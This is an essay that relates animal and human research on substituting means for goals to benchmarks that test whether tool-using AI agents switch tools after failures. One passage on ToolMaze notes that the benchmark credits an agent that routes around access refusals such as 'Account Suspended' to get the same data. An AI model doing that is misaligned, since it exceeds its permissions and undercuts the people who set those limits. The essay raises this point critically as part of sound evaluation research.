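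Hull (1934), in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, explained the result by conditioning. Hull proposed that an animal has a family of habits for getting from one place to a goal, ranked by preference, which is close to what we have called an equivalence class. The family is held together by an anticipatory goal reaction, a partial version of the response to food that begins before the animal reaches it. Subgoals have weaker reactions of the same kind. When a block frustrates the animal, it develops an inhibition against the path it has just taken, and the inhibition spreads to any other path that shares the subgoal. The medium path is already inhibited when the rat returns to the fork, so the rat takes the long path without needing a mental map of the maze.

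Hull's explanation has a gap, because the inhibition has to spread through the shared stretch but not through the food, which lies at the end of all three paths. Hull may also have conceded more than he intended. He describes the anticipatory reaction as a habit, but it is tied to the goal rather than to any one path, so it partly functions as an end specified separately from the paths. The two sides disagreed more about whether the rat knew the layout of the maze than about whether something in the rat represented the food.

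A path the rat has never used would be harder to explain as a stored fallback. In 1946, Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish taught rats a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and opened 18 new paths that fanned out in different directions. The most popular path, chosen by 36 per cent of the rats, ran close to where the food had been. But a lamp had stood near the food throughout, so the rats may simply have headed toward the light. Several later attempts to repeat the result failed. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, reviews this follow-up work and notes that psychology textbooks seem never to have mentioned it.

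Norman Maier tested whether rats could put together a route from parts, the maze equivalent of a composed substitute. Dewsbury describes a room with three tables joined by a raised pathway. The rats explored all of it, ate on one table, and then started from another. They found their way to the food, and Maier called this reasoning because the exploring and the eating had been separate experiences. Two other psychologists repeated his experiments and concluded that ordinary learning was enough to explain the results.

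A sudden solution is not proof that an animal understands the problem. Robert Yerkes, who studied chimpanzees, thought that an abrupt end to errors was a sign of understanding. Kenneth Spence gave chimpanzees similar problems and also saw sudden solutions, but the animals switched just as suddenly from one wrong strategy to another, and sometimes dropped the right one. Similarly, an agent that switches tools right after an error does not necessarily understand the problem.

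*Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires* (Epstein, 1987) gives an example of how past learning can look like invention. Pigeons in an earlier experiment had used a box to extend their reach. Epstein attributes this mainly to resurgence, in which responses that worked in the past return when the current one stops working. Resurgence is much like a stored fallback, but the response doesn't have to be stored as a fallback. Epstein could argue this because he had trained his pigeons himself and knew which responses they had learned.

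### Changing the end

All these experiments leave the food where it is and interfere with the way to it. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson interfered with the food instead. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned kind and others ill after they ate the free kind, so that each rat came to dislike one of the two. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

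The rats that had learned to dislike the earned pellet pressed the lever less than the other group. Since no pellets arrived during the test, they could not have learned then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They had learned separately that the lever gave this pellet and that this pellet was now bad, and they had to combine the two. An agent with only a stored value for pressing would have kept pressing as before. The other group had been ill too, so illness alone or a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference.

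Adams reported a year later that the effect depended on how long the rats had trained. After 100 rewarded presses they were sensitive to the change in the pellet, but after 500 they kept pressing anyway. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) summarizes later work that broadly fits this pattern, with behavior flexible at first and habitual after practice. It also describes studies in which animals' actions remained sensitive to the value of the food after researchers disrupted the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that supports habits.

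Long training does not always produce habits. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats with a choice of two actions, each earning a different food, remained sensitive to changes in the food's value even after extended practice. In people, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to create habits through long training had failed. An agent that has used one tool many times may therefore have formed a habit, but repeated use alone doesn't prove that it has.

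Animals acting from habit can return to deliberating. Mugan and colleagues describe a task in which rats run up a central track and turn left or right for food. With practice, the rats run the same smooth path each time. When the experimenters change which turn leads to food, without any signal, the rats' paths become variable again, and they often hesitate at the fork, looking one way and then the other. Their runs become uniform again once they have learned the new rule.

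This makes it harder to infer a separate end from substitution. If losing the usual means makes the animal deliberate again, a successful replacement shows that it *can* choose actions according to the end, but it may not have been doing so while the usual means still worked. To find out whether it was, an experimenter has to change the end while the preferred means still works, as Adams and Dickinson did.

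Experiments that change the end also have a limit. If a rat stops pressing a lever when it no longer wants the pellet, its pressing depended on the pellet. This doesn't show whether the rat would find another way to get pellets if someone took the lever away.

### Changed rewards and changed transitions

In a 2017 study with people, Ida Momennejad and colleagues compared the two kinds of change directly. In their first experiment, participants learned two short sequences of states. State 1 led to state 3 and then to state 5, which carried a large reward, while state 2 led to state 4 and then to state 6, which carried a small one, so participants preferred to start from state 1.

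They then learned about a change by starting only from states 3 and 4. In the *reward* condition, the rewards in states 5 and 6 were swapped. In the *transition* condition, the rewards stayed in place, but state 3 now led to 6 and state 4 led to 5. Both changes made state 2 the better starting state.

| | From state 1 | From state 2 | Better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 3, then 5 (large reward) | 4, then 6 (small reward) | 1 |
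| Rewards changed | 3, then 5 (small reward) | 4, then 6 (large reward) | 2 |
| Transitions changed | 3, then 6 (small reward) | 4, then 5 (large reward) | 2 |

A participant who searched a complete model of the sequences should change their preference equally in both conditions. A participant who relied on stored values for the starting states should not change it in either, because they had no new experience of starting there. Participants changed their preference in both conditions, but more when the rewards had moved. A third condition, in which nothing changed, gave a baseline for how much preferences drift on their own.

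We would expect this gap between the two conditions if people rely partly on a successor representation, which adapts better to a moved reward than to a blocked path, as in the earlier example of two routes. Because the participants still adjusted somewhat to new transitions, Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine this kind of stored prediction with some search.

A disabled tool is closer to the transition condition. The user still wants the euro price, but calling `get_price_eur` no longer leads to it. The reward condition is more like a user who decides that the price doesn't matter and asks for the dividend instead. The match is imperfect because each changed step in the experiment led somewhere else, while a disabled tool leads nowhere. Still, people who knew which rewards they wanted revised their choices less when the route changed, which supports the earlier point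 that an agent that fails to substitute may still have a separate end.

### Replacement among people

Karl Duncker, a German psychologist, studied what happens when the replacement is in plain sight but is being used for something else. In his box problem, from the 1930s, people had to fix small candles to a door. The table held many objects, including tacks and small cardboard boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door and stand the candles on them. All seven people who were given empty boxes solved the problem, but only three of seven did when the boxes held the candles, tacks and matches.

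Duncker called this difficulty *functional fixedness*. Someone who sees an object serving one function finds it harder to think of using it for another. His groups were tiny, but Robert Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952 with nearly 60 people and got a similar result. When the boxes were empty, 86 per cent solved the problem, compared with 41 per cent when they were full.

The experimenter told all of Duncker's participants the goal, and they all had the same boxes and tacks. Those who failed did not think of using a box as a shelf. Similarly, an agent that overlooks the portfolio tool as a way to find a share price may understand its goal just as clearly as those participants did.

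Students of Kurt Lewin in Berlin asked whether a replacement satisfies the original aim. Lewin thought that taking on a task creates a tension that lasts until the person finishes it. Maria Ovsiankina found in 1928 that interrupted people usually went back to the task when they had the chance, without being asked. Käte Lissner then interrupted children during a task, gave them a second one, such as modelling another figure in clay, and watched whether they still returned to the first. They were less likely to return if the second task was similar to the first and at least as difficult. Wera Mahler found that it also mattered whether people did the substitute task or only talked or thought about it.

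These studies are old, and a child may go back to a task because an adult seems to expect it. However, a 2025 meta-analysis by Romain Ghibellini and Beat Meier found a general tendency to resume interrupted tasks, which supports Ovsiankina's finding but not the later ones about substitutes. The meta-analysis did not support the more famous claim that people remember unfinished tasks better.

Returning to the original task can reveal that the experimenter misjudged the end. A child who makes a clay dog after an interruption and then goes back to the unfinished cat apparently wanted the cat, not just something made of clay, so the dog was outside the equivalence class for that child.

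In 2002, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues proposed *goal systems theory*, which treats goals and means as linked in a mental network. Several means may serve one goal, which makes them possible substitutes for one another, and one means may serve several goals. The links vary in strength, and each additional link tends to weaken the others. A person with one way to get to work should therefore associate it with work more strongly than a person with four ways associates each of them.

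In 2007, Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Kruglanski ran an experiment using a pen with a built-in laser pointer. Some participants used the pointer first. When all the participants later needed to write and could choose between this pen and an ordinary one, those who had used the pointer were less likely to choose the laser pen. It still wrote just as well, but using it as a pointer had apparently weakened its association with writing. People can therefore switch between equivalent means even when nothing is broken. To show that people switch because a means is disabled, researchers need to compare how often they switch when it is disabled with how often they switch when it still works.

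### What carries over to software agents

Measuring preferences carries over well to agents that use tools, and the blocked-path maze gives a reason to measure the second choice as well as the first. A tester could run the share-price task with every tool working, and then again with `get_price_eur` removed. If the agent reliably turns to the second price tool, the tester can make both tools depend on the same data feed, say so in their descriptions, and make the first fail with a message that the feed is down. An agent that follows its usual order will then try the second tool, while one that takes the shared feed into account will skip it and use something else, such as the portfolio tool.

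A tester can also change what the user needs partway through a conversation and, like Adams and Dickinson, include a comparison group. After several requests for euro prices, the user could mention that the account now settles in dollars, and then ask for the next price. In a comparison run, the user would send a message of the same length about a change that doesn't affect which tool to use. If the agent keeps calling `get_price_eur` and reporting euros in both runs, its earlier calls probably influence its choice more than the user's need does. A tester can vary the number of earlier requests as a rough substitute for long training, though repetition within a conversation doesn't change the model's weights as practice changes a rat's brain.

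Lewin's resumption test needs adapting because an agent has no free time to return to a task. After the agent has obtained a price elsewhere but before it answers, the software could report that the first tool is working again. If the agent then calls that tool, it might not regard the substitute as good enough. It might also be sensibly checking the price, so the tester would need a comparison run in which the first tool never failed and the agent had the same chance to check.

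The hardest control to carry over from these experiments to large language models is making sure that a solution is new to the subject. Tolman's group could be sure that no rat had run down the new paths in the sunburst maze, and Epstein knew what his pigeons had learned because he had taught them. Nobody has a comparable record for a large language model, which may have read many times about a route that it has never taken in testing. It has almost certainly read about converting currencies and about what to do when a data service goes down. It has probably also read Duncker's solution, which complicates using his problem to test language models for functional fixedness.

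The relation between an invented tool and the end it serves has to be new, not just the tool's name, since the model may recognize an ordinary currency converter under any name. The tester has to explain enough about the tool for the agent to work out that relation, but must not state it outright.

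## Agent tests with a ready replacement tool

ToolMaze and Bench2Robust, two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) from the summer of 2026, test whether an agent that loses one tool will switch to another that does the same job. Zhu and colleagues introduced ToolMaze in *When Tools Fail*.

### The tasks in ToolMaze

Zhu and colleagues wrote 270 simulated tools by hand, modelling them on real services such as weather feeds, calendars and smart-home controls. Each tool looks up its answers in a fixed table, so every model works in the same simulated environment. The tools form 126 groups of alternatives. In 44 groups one tool can replace another, in 26 one tool can replace several steps, and in 56 one chain of tools can replace another chain.

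To make a task, Zhu and colleagues have a language model pick some tools and link them into a graph in which the output of one step feeds a later one. Software lists the valid paths through the graph, and then a language model writes the user's request. Another model sees only the request and tries to reconstruct the steps, and the task is kept only if the reconstruction matches. If the list of paths is complete, the researchers know the equivalence class before any agent starts.

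There are 100 tasks at each of four levels.

| Level | What can replace a failed tool | Average steps | Valid paths per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Nothing | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | One other tool, or several steps in place of one | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | A different chain of tools | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | Several such choices in the same task | 11.0 | 6 |

Each of the 400 tasks comes in five versions, for a total of 2,000 instances. One version has no fault. Each of the other four has a different kind of fault, which is either temporary or permanent and either explicit or implicit. An explicit fault returns an error message, and an implicit fault returns a well-formed answer that makes no sense.

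A C2 task with an explicit permanent fault most closely matches our definition of substitution. In one smart-home example, the tool `set_light_state` fails permanently. One model takes the alternative path and finishes the remaining steps. Another doesn't retry or look for a different path, and it skips a status check that still works.

### Disabling whichever tool the agent calls first

ToolMaze leaves every tool working until the agent calls one that belongs to a group of alternatives. That tool then fails, and the software marks the group as used, so the other tools in it work normally. At level C4, ToolMaze triggers a failure separately for each group, and one run may need several replacements.

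The ToolMaze rule always disables the tool that the agent has just chosen. If an agent has two weather tools and calls the first in 70 per cent of runs, the rule disables the first tool in those runs and the second in the other 30 per cent. A tester who always disabled the first tool would learn nothing about substitution from that 30 per cent, and one who chose at random would miss the agent's choice half the time. With the ToolMaze rule, the tester doesn't need separate runs to measure the agent's preference, and it doesn't matter if the preference comes only from the order in which the tools are listed.

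A drawback of the rule is that the agent always makes the failed call and reads the error before it chooses again. The agent can then pass by following a stored order of preference, as it can when a route is closed at the fork, especially since a C2 task has only one valid path left.

The reason a tool failed also matters. Of the twelve error messages ToolMaze uses for permanent faults, five are refusals of access, including "Account Suspended" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". An agent that then gets the same data through another tool counts as having recovered, though in real use it might have exceeded its permissions. A cautious agent that stopped to ask would lose marks.

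### Success, recovery and cost

Zhu and colleagues report three measures. The *task success rate* is the share of all runs in which the agent completes the task or, where no path remains, stops correctly. The *perturbation recovery rate* covers only runs in which the agent met the fault:

recovery rate = runs with a fault and a recovery / runs with a fault.

An agent can recover by retrying after a temporary fault, switching to another path, or correctly stopping when no path is left.

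The *recovery cost* of a run that met the fault is

cost = 1 − (c* / max(c, c*)) × success.

Here c is the number of tool calls the agent made from the first faulty response to the end, c* is the fewest that would have been enough, and success is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it failed. If four calls would have been enough and the agent finished in five, the cost is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. If it failed, the cost is 1.

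Zhu and colleagues average this cost over all runs and count runs that never reached the fault as zero, which lowers the average for agents that go wrong earlier. On C2 tasks with explicit permanent faults, GLM-5.1 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B both average about 0.28. But their recovery rates imply that GLM-5.1 reached the fault in 94 of its 100 runs and Qwen3.5-35B in only 62. Over those runs alone, their average costs are about 0.30 and 0.45.

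### How often agents switched

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with two prompts. The standard prompt doesn't mention failure, while the failure-aware prompt warns that tools may fail.

On C2 tasks with explicit permanent faults, the nine models under the standard prompt recovered in 45 to 69 per cent of the runs that met the fault, averaging 57 per cent. Under the failure-aware prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the six open-weight models recovered in 52 to 73 per cent. In a few of these recoveries, the model may have replaced the tool with several steps rather than a single other tool, because C2 includes some groups that work this way.

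The headline figures look much worse. Under the failure-aware prompt, average recovery was 81.44 per cent for explicit temporary faults and 38.12 per cent for explicit permanent ones. The second figure averages over all four levels, and at C1 the only correct response is to stop. Averaging the appendix results for the same seven models separates the levels:

| Recovery from explicit permanent faults | Standard prompt | Failure-aware prompt |
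|---|---|---|
| C1: stop | 11% | 29% |
| C2: switch to a ready replacement | 55% | 61% |
| C3: switch to another chain | 25% | 27% |
| C4: several choices | 22% | 24% |

At C2, with the failure-aware prompt, these models recovered from 79 per cent of explicit temporary faults. Their recovery rate was therefore about 18 points lower, not 43, when they had to switch tools than when they could retry.

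Even 61 per cent may understate how well the agents switch. At C2, recovery nearly coincides with finishing the task, although Zhu and colleagues describe the two as independent. GLM-5.1, for example, had 65 recoveries and 67 successes under the standard prompt. An agent that would have failed the task anyway may therefore count as having failed to recover.

Comparing success with and without the fault gives a rough control for this. Without the fault, the seven models completed 59 per cent of C2 tasks on average. When they permanently lost a tool, they completed 51 per cent under the standard prompt and 58 per cent under the failure-aware one. The comparison with the failure-aware prompt isn't quite fair, since the fault-free runs used the standard prompt and the longer prompt may help in other ways. Still, losing a tool that had a ready replacement reduced most of these agents' success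 only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main exception, falling from 81 to 55 per cent under the standard prompt.

When nothing failed, the same models completed 59 per cent of C3 tasks, as they had with C2 tasks. With a permanent explicit fault and the standard prompt, they completed only 23 per cent. The agent has to switch to a chain that shares no tools with the first, a difficulty that the benchmarks Hell or High Water and PlanBench-XL examine more closely. Scoring may also account for part of the drop, because Zhu and colleagues leave less efficient chains off their list of valid paths, and an agent that reached the result by an unlisted combination might not get credit.

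The agent also has to notice the fault. On C2 tasks where the tool permanently returned nonsense instead of an error, the seven models recovered in only 31 per cent of cases under the failure-aware prompt, although the same kinds of replacement were available.

Small differences between these figures mean little, because each figure comes from at most 100 runs per model. Qwen3.6-27B completed 33 of the 100 C2 tasks in one set of fault-free runs and 47 in another, apparently with the same prompt. All nine models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

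### The hint and the size of the model

The failure-aware prompt instructs the agent to check that tool outputs make sense and to stop and report if nothing works. It also includes a note that different combinations of tools may accomplish a sub-task, but it doesn't identify which tools are equivalent. Zhu and colleagues found that the prompt raised every model's overall score by 1.5 to 20.8 points.

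For permanent explicit faults, the hint raised average recovery by 18 points at C1 (stopping) and by 5 at C2 (switching). The agents apparently needed more reminding that they could give up than that they could try another tool.

The hint greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's recovery from temporary faults. At C2, its recovery rate on explicit ones rose from 65 to 90 per cent. The hint provided no new tools or operations, so the model must already have been able to recover in many of the runs where it had failed to.

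Zhu and colleagues also tested whether larger models recover better by fitting a line through the results of the six open-weight models. For each tenfold increase in parameters, success without faults rose by 17.85 points, about 3.66 times the 4.88-point rise in recovery. They concluded that recovery is a distinct capability that may need its own training.

This may well be true of recovery as a whole, but the fit is weak evidence about switching. The recovery score combines retrying, switching and stopping, and it includes the implicit faults, which nearly every model handled badly. The six models also come from four developers who trained them differently.

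Two Qwen3.5 models show a different pattern. Fault-free success under the standard prompt was almost the same for the 35-billion-parameter model (41.5 per cent) and the 397-billion-parameter model (42.0 per cent), while recovery from permanent explicit faults at C2 rose from 47 to 57 per cent. With about 60 relevant runs for each model, that rise could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that switching tools lags behind fault-free success as models get larger.

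### Retry, switch or stop

Chen and colleagues built Bench2Robust, released in August 2026, to control which response an episode requires. The software sits between an agent and the tools of an existing benchmark. Most of the experiments use a simulated shop in which the agent handles returns, exchanges and address changes.

A *fallback class* is a set of tools or paths that each supply the information a task needs in a different way. The shop has 16 tools, and Chen and colleagues add five more to create such classes. One new tool finds a product by its name instead of its ID number. Another identifies a customer from an order number, whereas the original tools use an email address or a name and postcode. A third checks in one call whether an item is available for exchange, which otherwise takes a product lookup and a comparison. The original tools form the composed substitute for this third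 tool.

Each episode follows one of three scenarios:

- In the *retry* scenario, no path is permanently closed, and the agent can succeed by trying the original tool again.
- In the *switch* scenario, the software picks a fallback class that the task needs and blocks one side of it at random for the whole episode.
- In the *impossible* scenario, it blocks every path, and the agent should pass the customer to a human.

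Chen and colleagues train agents on all three scenarios but score them only on the first two, because stopping earns no credit on the underlying benchmarks. Some switch episodes don't require a switch, since the tool blocked at random may be one the agent wasn't going to use.

The pass rates don't measure switching alone. Besides the blocks, each call to a working tool has a 26 per cent chance of returning an explicit error and a 14 per cent chance of returning incomplete, outdated or false data with no warning. The software allows at most five such faults in an episode and two in a row on the same tool. The replacement can therefore fail too, and an agent that switches correctly may still fail the task because it later gets a false price.

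In a test with the shop's original tools, Chen and colleagues cut the rate of these random faults from 40 to 5 per cent, and the untrained model's pass rate rose from 21.6 to 53.2 per cent. They describe the 40 per cent rate as a deliberate stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail.

### Was knowledge of the alternatives missing?

An agent might fail to switch because it doesn't know which tools are equivalent. If so, telling it should help. Chen and colleagues added a block of text to the agent's instructions with three parts:

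- A map pairs each tool with its fallback and notes any difference, such as a summary in place of full details.
- A set of rules instructs the agent to retry at least once, to check the data after switching, and to pass the customer to a human only after trying the alternatives.
- A list of estimates gives the chance of completing the task after a particular tool returns a particular error.

Each estimate is α / (α + β), where α grows with every past episode that ended well after that error and β grows with every one that ended badly. With α = 6 and β = 4, the text would give 0.6. The agent may have recovered in some way other than retrying, so this isn't the chance that a retry will work.

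The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. Without faults, it passed 64.3 per cent of 402 tasks that Chen and colleagues had kept out of training. With faults, it did as follows:

| Pass rate with faults | Original tools | Five tools added |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Recovery text | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Both | 40.8% | 45.5% |

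The recovery text added 16.8 points with the original tools and 11.7 with the larger set. With Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size, it added 6.0 points with the original tools and 1.8 with the larger set. If the text had helped mainly by revealing which tools are equivalent, we might expect it to help more with the larger set, which has more equivalents.

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of different parts of the text, using all 1,339 shop tasks and the original tools. The model passed 23.2 per cent of the tasks with no text, 24.9 per cent with only the estimates, 33.7 per cent with the map, the rules and uninformative estimates, and 37.8 per cent with the full text. Updating the estimates after each episode raised the last two figures to 40.8 and 41.6 per cent, but the updates relied on the benchmark's success or failure result for each task, which an agent in real use often wouldn't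 have.

So the map and the rules together account for most of the gain from the fixed text. Chen and colleagues did not test the two separately and acknowledge that the effect of each is unresolved.

Some indirect evidence points to the rules. The recovery text helped most with timeouts, rate limits, server errors and garbled responses, which a simple retry will often fix. It added 18 to 25 points for these errors, but only about 12 for login errors and changed data formats. The untrained model also seems to have given up early. Its episodes averaged 11.9 steps without faults but only about 10 with them, although recovering from a fault takes extra steps. An instruction to retry before handing the customer over could help such an agent a lot, whether or not it knew which tools were equivalent.

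The five added tools also helped the model somewhat without a map. Its pass rate with no help was 31.9 per cent with these tools and 20.1 per cent without them. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the blocks differ between the two settings, and on all 1,339 tasks the pass rate rose only from 23.2 to 26.4 per cent.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, describe two other experiments in which agents received a list of options after a failure. In one, feedback that named the permitted alternatives raised the number of repaired tasks from 14 to 36 out of 50 for one model. In the other, a note attached to the tool's result named the problem and the tools available for recovery, and success on ToolMaze rose from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent across four models. Naming the options may have helped in both cases, but the note in the second experiment also pointed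 out the problem, which the agents may otherwise have missed.

The way an error reaches the model also affects success. Woo and colleagues restated detected errors in a new user message with a sentence of advice, which raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 10 to 14 points. Most of the gain came on temporary faults.

A tester could find out whether agents lacked knowledge of which tools are equivalent by giving one group only the map, another only the rules, a third both and a fourth neither. The test should have no random faults and should disable the tool that the agent calls first. If the map alone led agents to switch tools where they would otherwise have failed, they had lacked that knowledge. If the rules alone did so, they had known enough but stopped too soon. Neither result would show that an agent with the map works back from its goal, because the map lists the fallbacks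 and the agent need only follow it.

### What training added

Chen and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning on 937 shop tasks. A completed task earned a reward of up to 1, less 0.02 for every turn after the twelfth, so finishing in 17 turns earned 0.9. An incomplete task earned at most 0.3, depending on how many required actions the agent had taken. Repeating the same call four times cut the reward to zero. Switching earned no reward of its own, so the agent gained from it only if it helped with the task.

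Training began with only retry episodes and ended with a mix of 30 per cent retry, 45 per cent switch and 25 per cent impossible episodes. The recovery text stayed in the prompt throughout, because reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from when a model rarely recovers. Two standard training methods without the text left the model's score with the original tools within a point of its starting score.

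Once trained, the model kept part of the gain even when Chen and colleagues removed the text. Its pass rate was 6.3 points higher than the untrained model's with the original tools, and 6.9 points higher with the larger set. The model had seen the tools before, though not the tasks, so it could have learned to call `get_orders_for_user` when `get_order_details` fails, which would be a stored fallback.

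In tests with unfamiliar tools, and without any text about those tools, training in the shop raised the pass rate by 2.7 points on airline tasks and by 1.5 points on a general test of function calls. On telephone-support tasks, the change was too small to distinguish from noise. These results are consistent with the model having learned mostly about one shop's tools, along with a little general persistence. They are not good evidence that it learned to find replacements by working back from the goal. Chen and colleagues trained each model only once, so another training run might give different results.

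In one of their examples, a customer wanted to exchange a coffee machine and a laptop. When the tool for order details returned an error about an unknown field, the trained model called the tool that summarizes all of a customer's orders. It then used two more tools to collect the missing product information and completed the exchange. On the same task, the untrained model got a garbled response to its first call and immediately passed the customer to a human, although it could have looked the customer up by email.

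The two runs had different random faults, so they aren't a controlled comparison. The error in the trained model's run also appears to have been one of these faults. If so, the tool wasn't disabled, and retrying it might have worked without the equivalent path the agent found.

### An unplanned switch between map services

In all these tests, researchers decided beforehand which tools were equivalent. In an example from *SING* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the agent found a replacement that the task's designers hadn't listed. SING lets an agent search a library of 7,471 tools on 779 servers instead of reading all their descriptions at the start. The task was to find the straight-line distance between two national parks in Alaska, Gates of the Arctic and Glacier Bay. The official solution used one server with data on national parks and another that runs code.

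The agent used neither. It searched for tools that turn place names into coordinates and got five servers. It tried a Google Maps server first, but that server was unavailable and offered no tools. The agent then turned to OpenStreetMap, a free map service, and obtained the coordinates of both parks. It worked out the distance itself, without a tool, using the haversine formula:

d = 2R arcsin √[sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2)].

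Here R is the Earth's radius, φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. The agent's answer was about 1,279 kilometres, within a kilometre of what the formula gives for those coordinates. The reference answer was 1,283.5 kilometres, and the judge, another language model, accepted the difference of about a third of a per cent.

In this run, the agent tried Google Maps, lost access to it, and got the coordinates from OpenStreetMap instead, which was a substitution in the strict sense. The agent also did the calculation without the code server, but this was not a substitution because the server had not been disabled and the agent never tried it. Whether the calculation counts as equivalent also depends on the limits of the task. ToolMaze's prompts require every fact to come from a tool call, so the same answer might have failed there.

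Shi and colleagues chose this run to show that an official solution isn't always the only valid one, and a single chosen run can't show how often agents replace a lost tool this way. The agent chose OpenStreetMap even though its search had also returned a second Google Maps server, whose name was much closer to that of the lost one. An agent that went by similarity of name would probably have tried that server next. The published record of the run doesn't give the agent's reason. It may have guessed that the two Google Maps servers would fail together, or it may have been more familiar with OpenStreetMap.

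## Agent tests with longer routes and look-alike tools

OpenStreetMap could replace Google Maps in a single step because both services return coordinates. Often, though, no remaining tool returns what the disabled one did, and the agent has to combine several tools into a composed substitute. Agents tested on ToolMaze did much worse when they had to switch to a different chain of tools. Two other benchmarks help explain why by varying how hard the new route is to find, how long it is, and how many wrong tools look right.

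### One database question, two routes

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions for answering them. Wang and colleagues started from a public collection of questions paired with queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, and kept the questions whose query contains a smaller query. For each question, software created one function that runs the whole query, a second that runs only the inner query, and a third that runs the outer query on the inner query's result.

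One question asks for the ID numbers and salaries of the employees who report to Shelley. The direct route is `function_987`, which takes a manager's first name and returns the ID and salary of everyone who reports to that manager. The longer route begins with `function_985`, which takes a first name and returns that person's ID. The agent then gives this ID to `function_986`, which returns the people who report to the manager with that ID. In short,

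function_987(name) = function_986(function_985(name)).

Shelley's ID is 205, and the only person who reports to 205 is employee 206, whose salary is 8,300. Finding Shelley's ID is a subgoal only on the longer route.

The functions and their inputs have meaningless names, so an agent can't guess what they do. It has to type a description into a search tool, which returns up to nine functions with short summaries. It can then ask for a function's full documentation.

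As in ToolMaze, when the agent calls a function that belongs to a known solution, the software makes that function return an error from then on. An agent that starts with `function_985` loses that function and has to find `function_987`, so the substitute can be either the composition or the single function.

In a successful run that Wang and colleagues publish, the agent called `function_987` and got an error with an instruction to try a different function. It considered `function_986`, read the documentation and noted that it didn't have Shelley's ID. It then searched for "employee manager id", but the results included the broken function again and not `function_985`. The agent added "first name" to its search, found `function_985` and answered correctly.

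The agent started from a function that returns the required result, identified the input it lacked, and made getting that input a subgoal. It probably wasn't following a stored fallback, because the model could not have learned in training what to do when `function_987` fails. It may well have learned the general pattern of looking up a person's ID and then using it, which is routine in database work. But applying that pattern to unfamiliar functions is closer to working backward from the goal than to following a stored list of fallbacks.

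### How far accuracy fell

| Accuracy | Nothing disabled | First suitable function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since all five models date from 2024 or early 2025 and none reasons at length before answering. Each kept between 55 and 63 per cent of its original accuracy. Larger versions of Llama and Qwen did better overall but also lost accuracy when a function failed.

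The results don't support the explanation that agents failed because composing functions is difficult. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 43.2 per cent of cases when the remaining route took several calls and 38.3 per cent when it took only one. The corresponding figures were 37.3 and 39.9 per cent for GPT-4o, and 40.0 and 14.5 per cent for Llama 3.1.

The agent's first call determines which route remains, which confounds this comparison. An agent left with the direct function must have started with part of the longer route, perhaps because its searches hadn't found the direct function. If so, it then has to find the function it missed, so single-call substitutes may look harder than they are.

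### Finding the pieces

Wang and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what went wrong. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the right function never appeared in the search results in 57 per cent of failures, and in another 26 per cent it appeared but the agent never used it. The agent failed to link functions together in 12 per cent and failed to use a correct function properly in 6 per cent. For GPT-4o, the shares were 53, 25, 9 and 14 per cent respectively. For both models, about four in five failures were therefore failures to find or recognize a function.

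Some of these failures were not caused by disabling a function. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed about 237 of the 830 questions when every function worked, and 489 when one failed. If the 489 include the same 237, those questions make up almost half of the failures in the breakdown.

The search tool makes composed substitutes hard to find because it looks for functions whose descriptions resemble the query. A query worded like the user's question tends to match the direct function best, even after that function has stopped working. The pieces of the longer route match less well because each covers only part of the question. To find `function_985`, the agent has to describe the missing piece instead of what the user wants.

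In another version of the test, the agent has no search tool and instead sees a list of functions in its prompt. The list always includes the functions for both routes, plus a varying number of irrelevant ones. With only the three relevant functions listed, Qwen2.5 lost little accuracy when one failed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, apparently also with a function disabled, failed 211 questions when it had three functions and 510 when it had 81.

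| Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures, calculated from the published shares | 3 functions | 81 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the right function | 69 | 280 |
| Failed to link functions | 34 | 79 |
| Failed to use a correct function properly | 108 | 151 |

Failure to pick out the right function accounts for about 70 per cent of the increase.

Substitution is easy with the three-function list because an agent that loses the direct function has only the two component functions left and can find the answer by elimination. Success there shows that these models could usually link two functions, even if they didn't work backward from the goal, so an inability to link functions can't explain most of their failures in the large library.

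If an agent can build the longer route when it is shown the tools it needs, but fails when it has to find them among thousands, it may still have kept the same end. Its search queries would be better evidence of this than its score. If it keeps searching for ways to identify Shelley's staff, it is still pursuing what the user asked for, however badly it searches.

Stating the goal more clearly may also help. Wang and colleagues added a hint to each question to remove ambiguity, for example about whether the user meant national or regional elections. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 7.0 points when all functions worked and by 12.4 points when one failed. The hints probably helped more after a failure because the agent then had to judge whether a less obvious function returned the right data. However, the hints lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy in both conditions.

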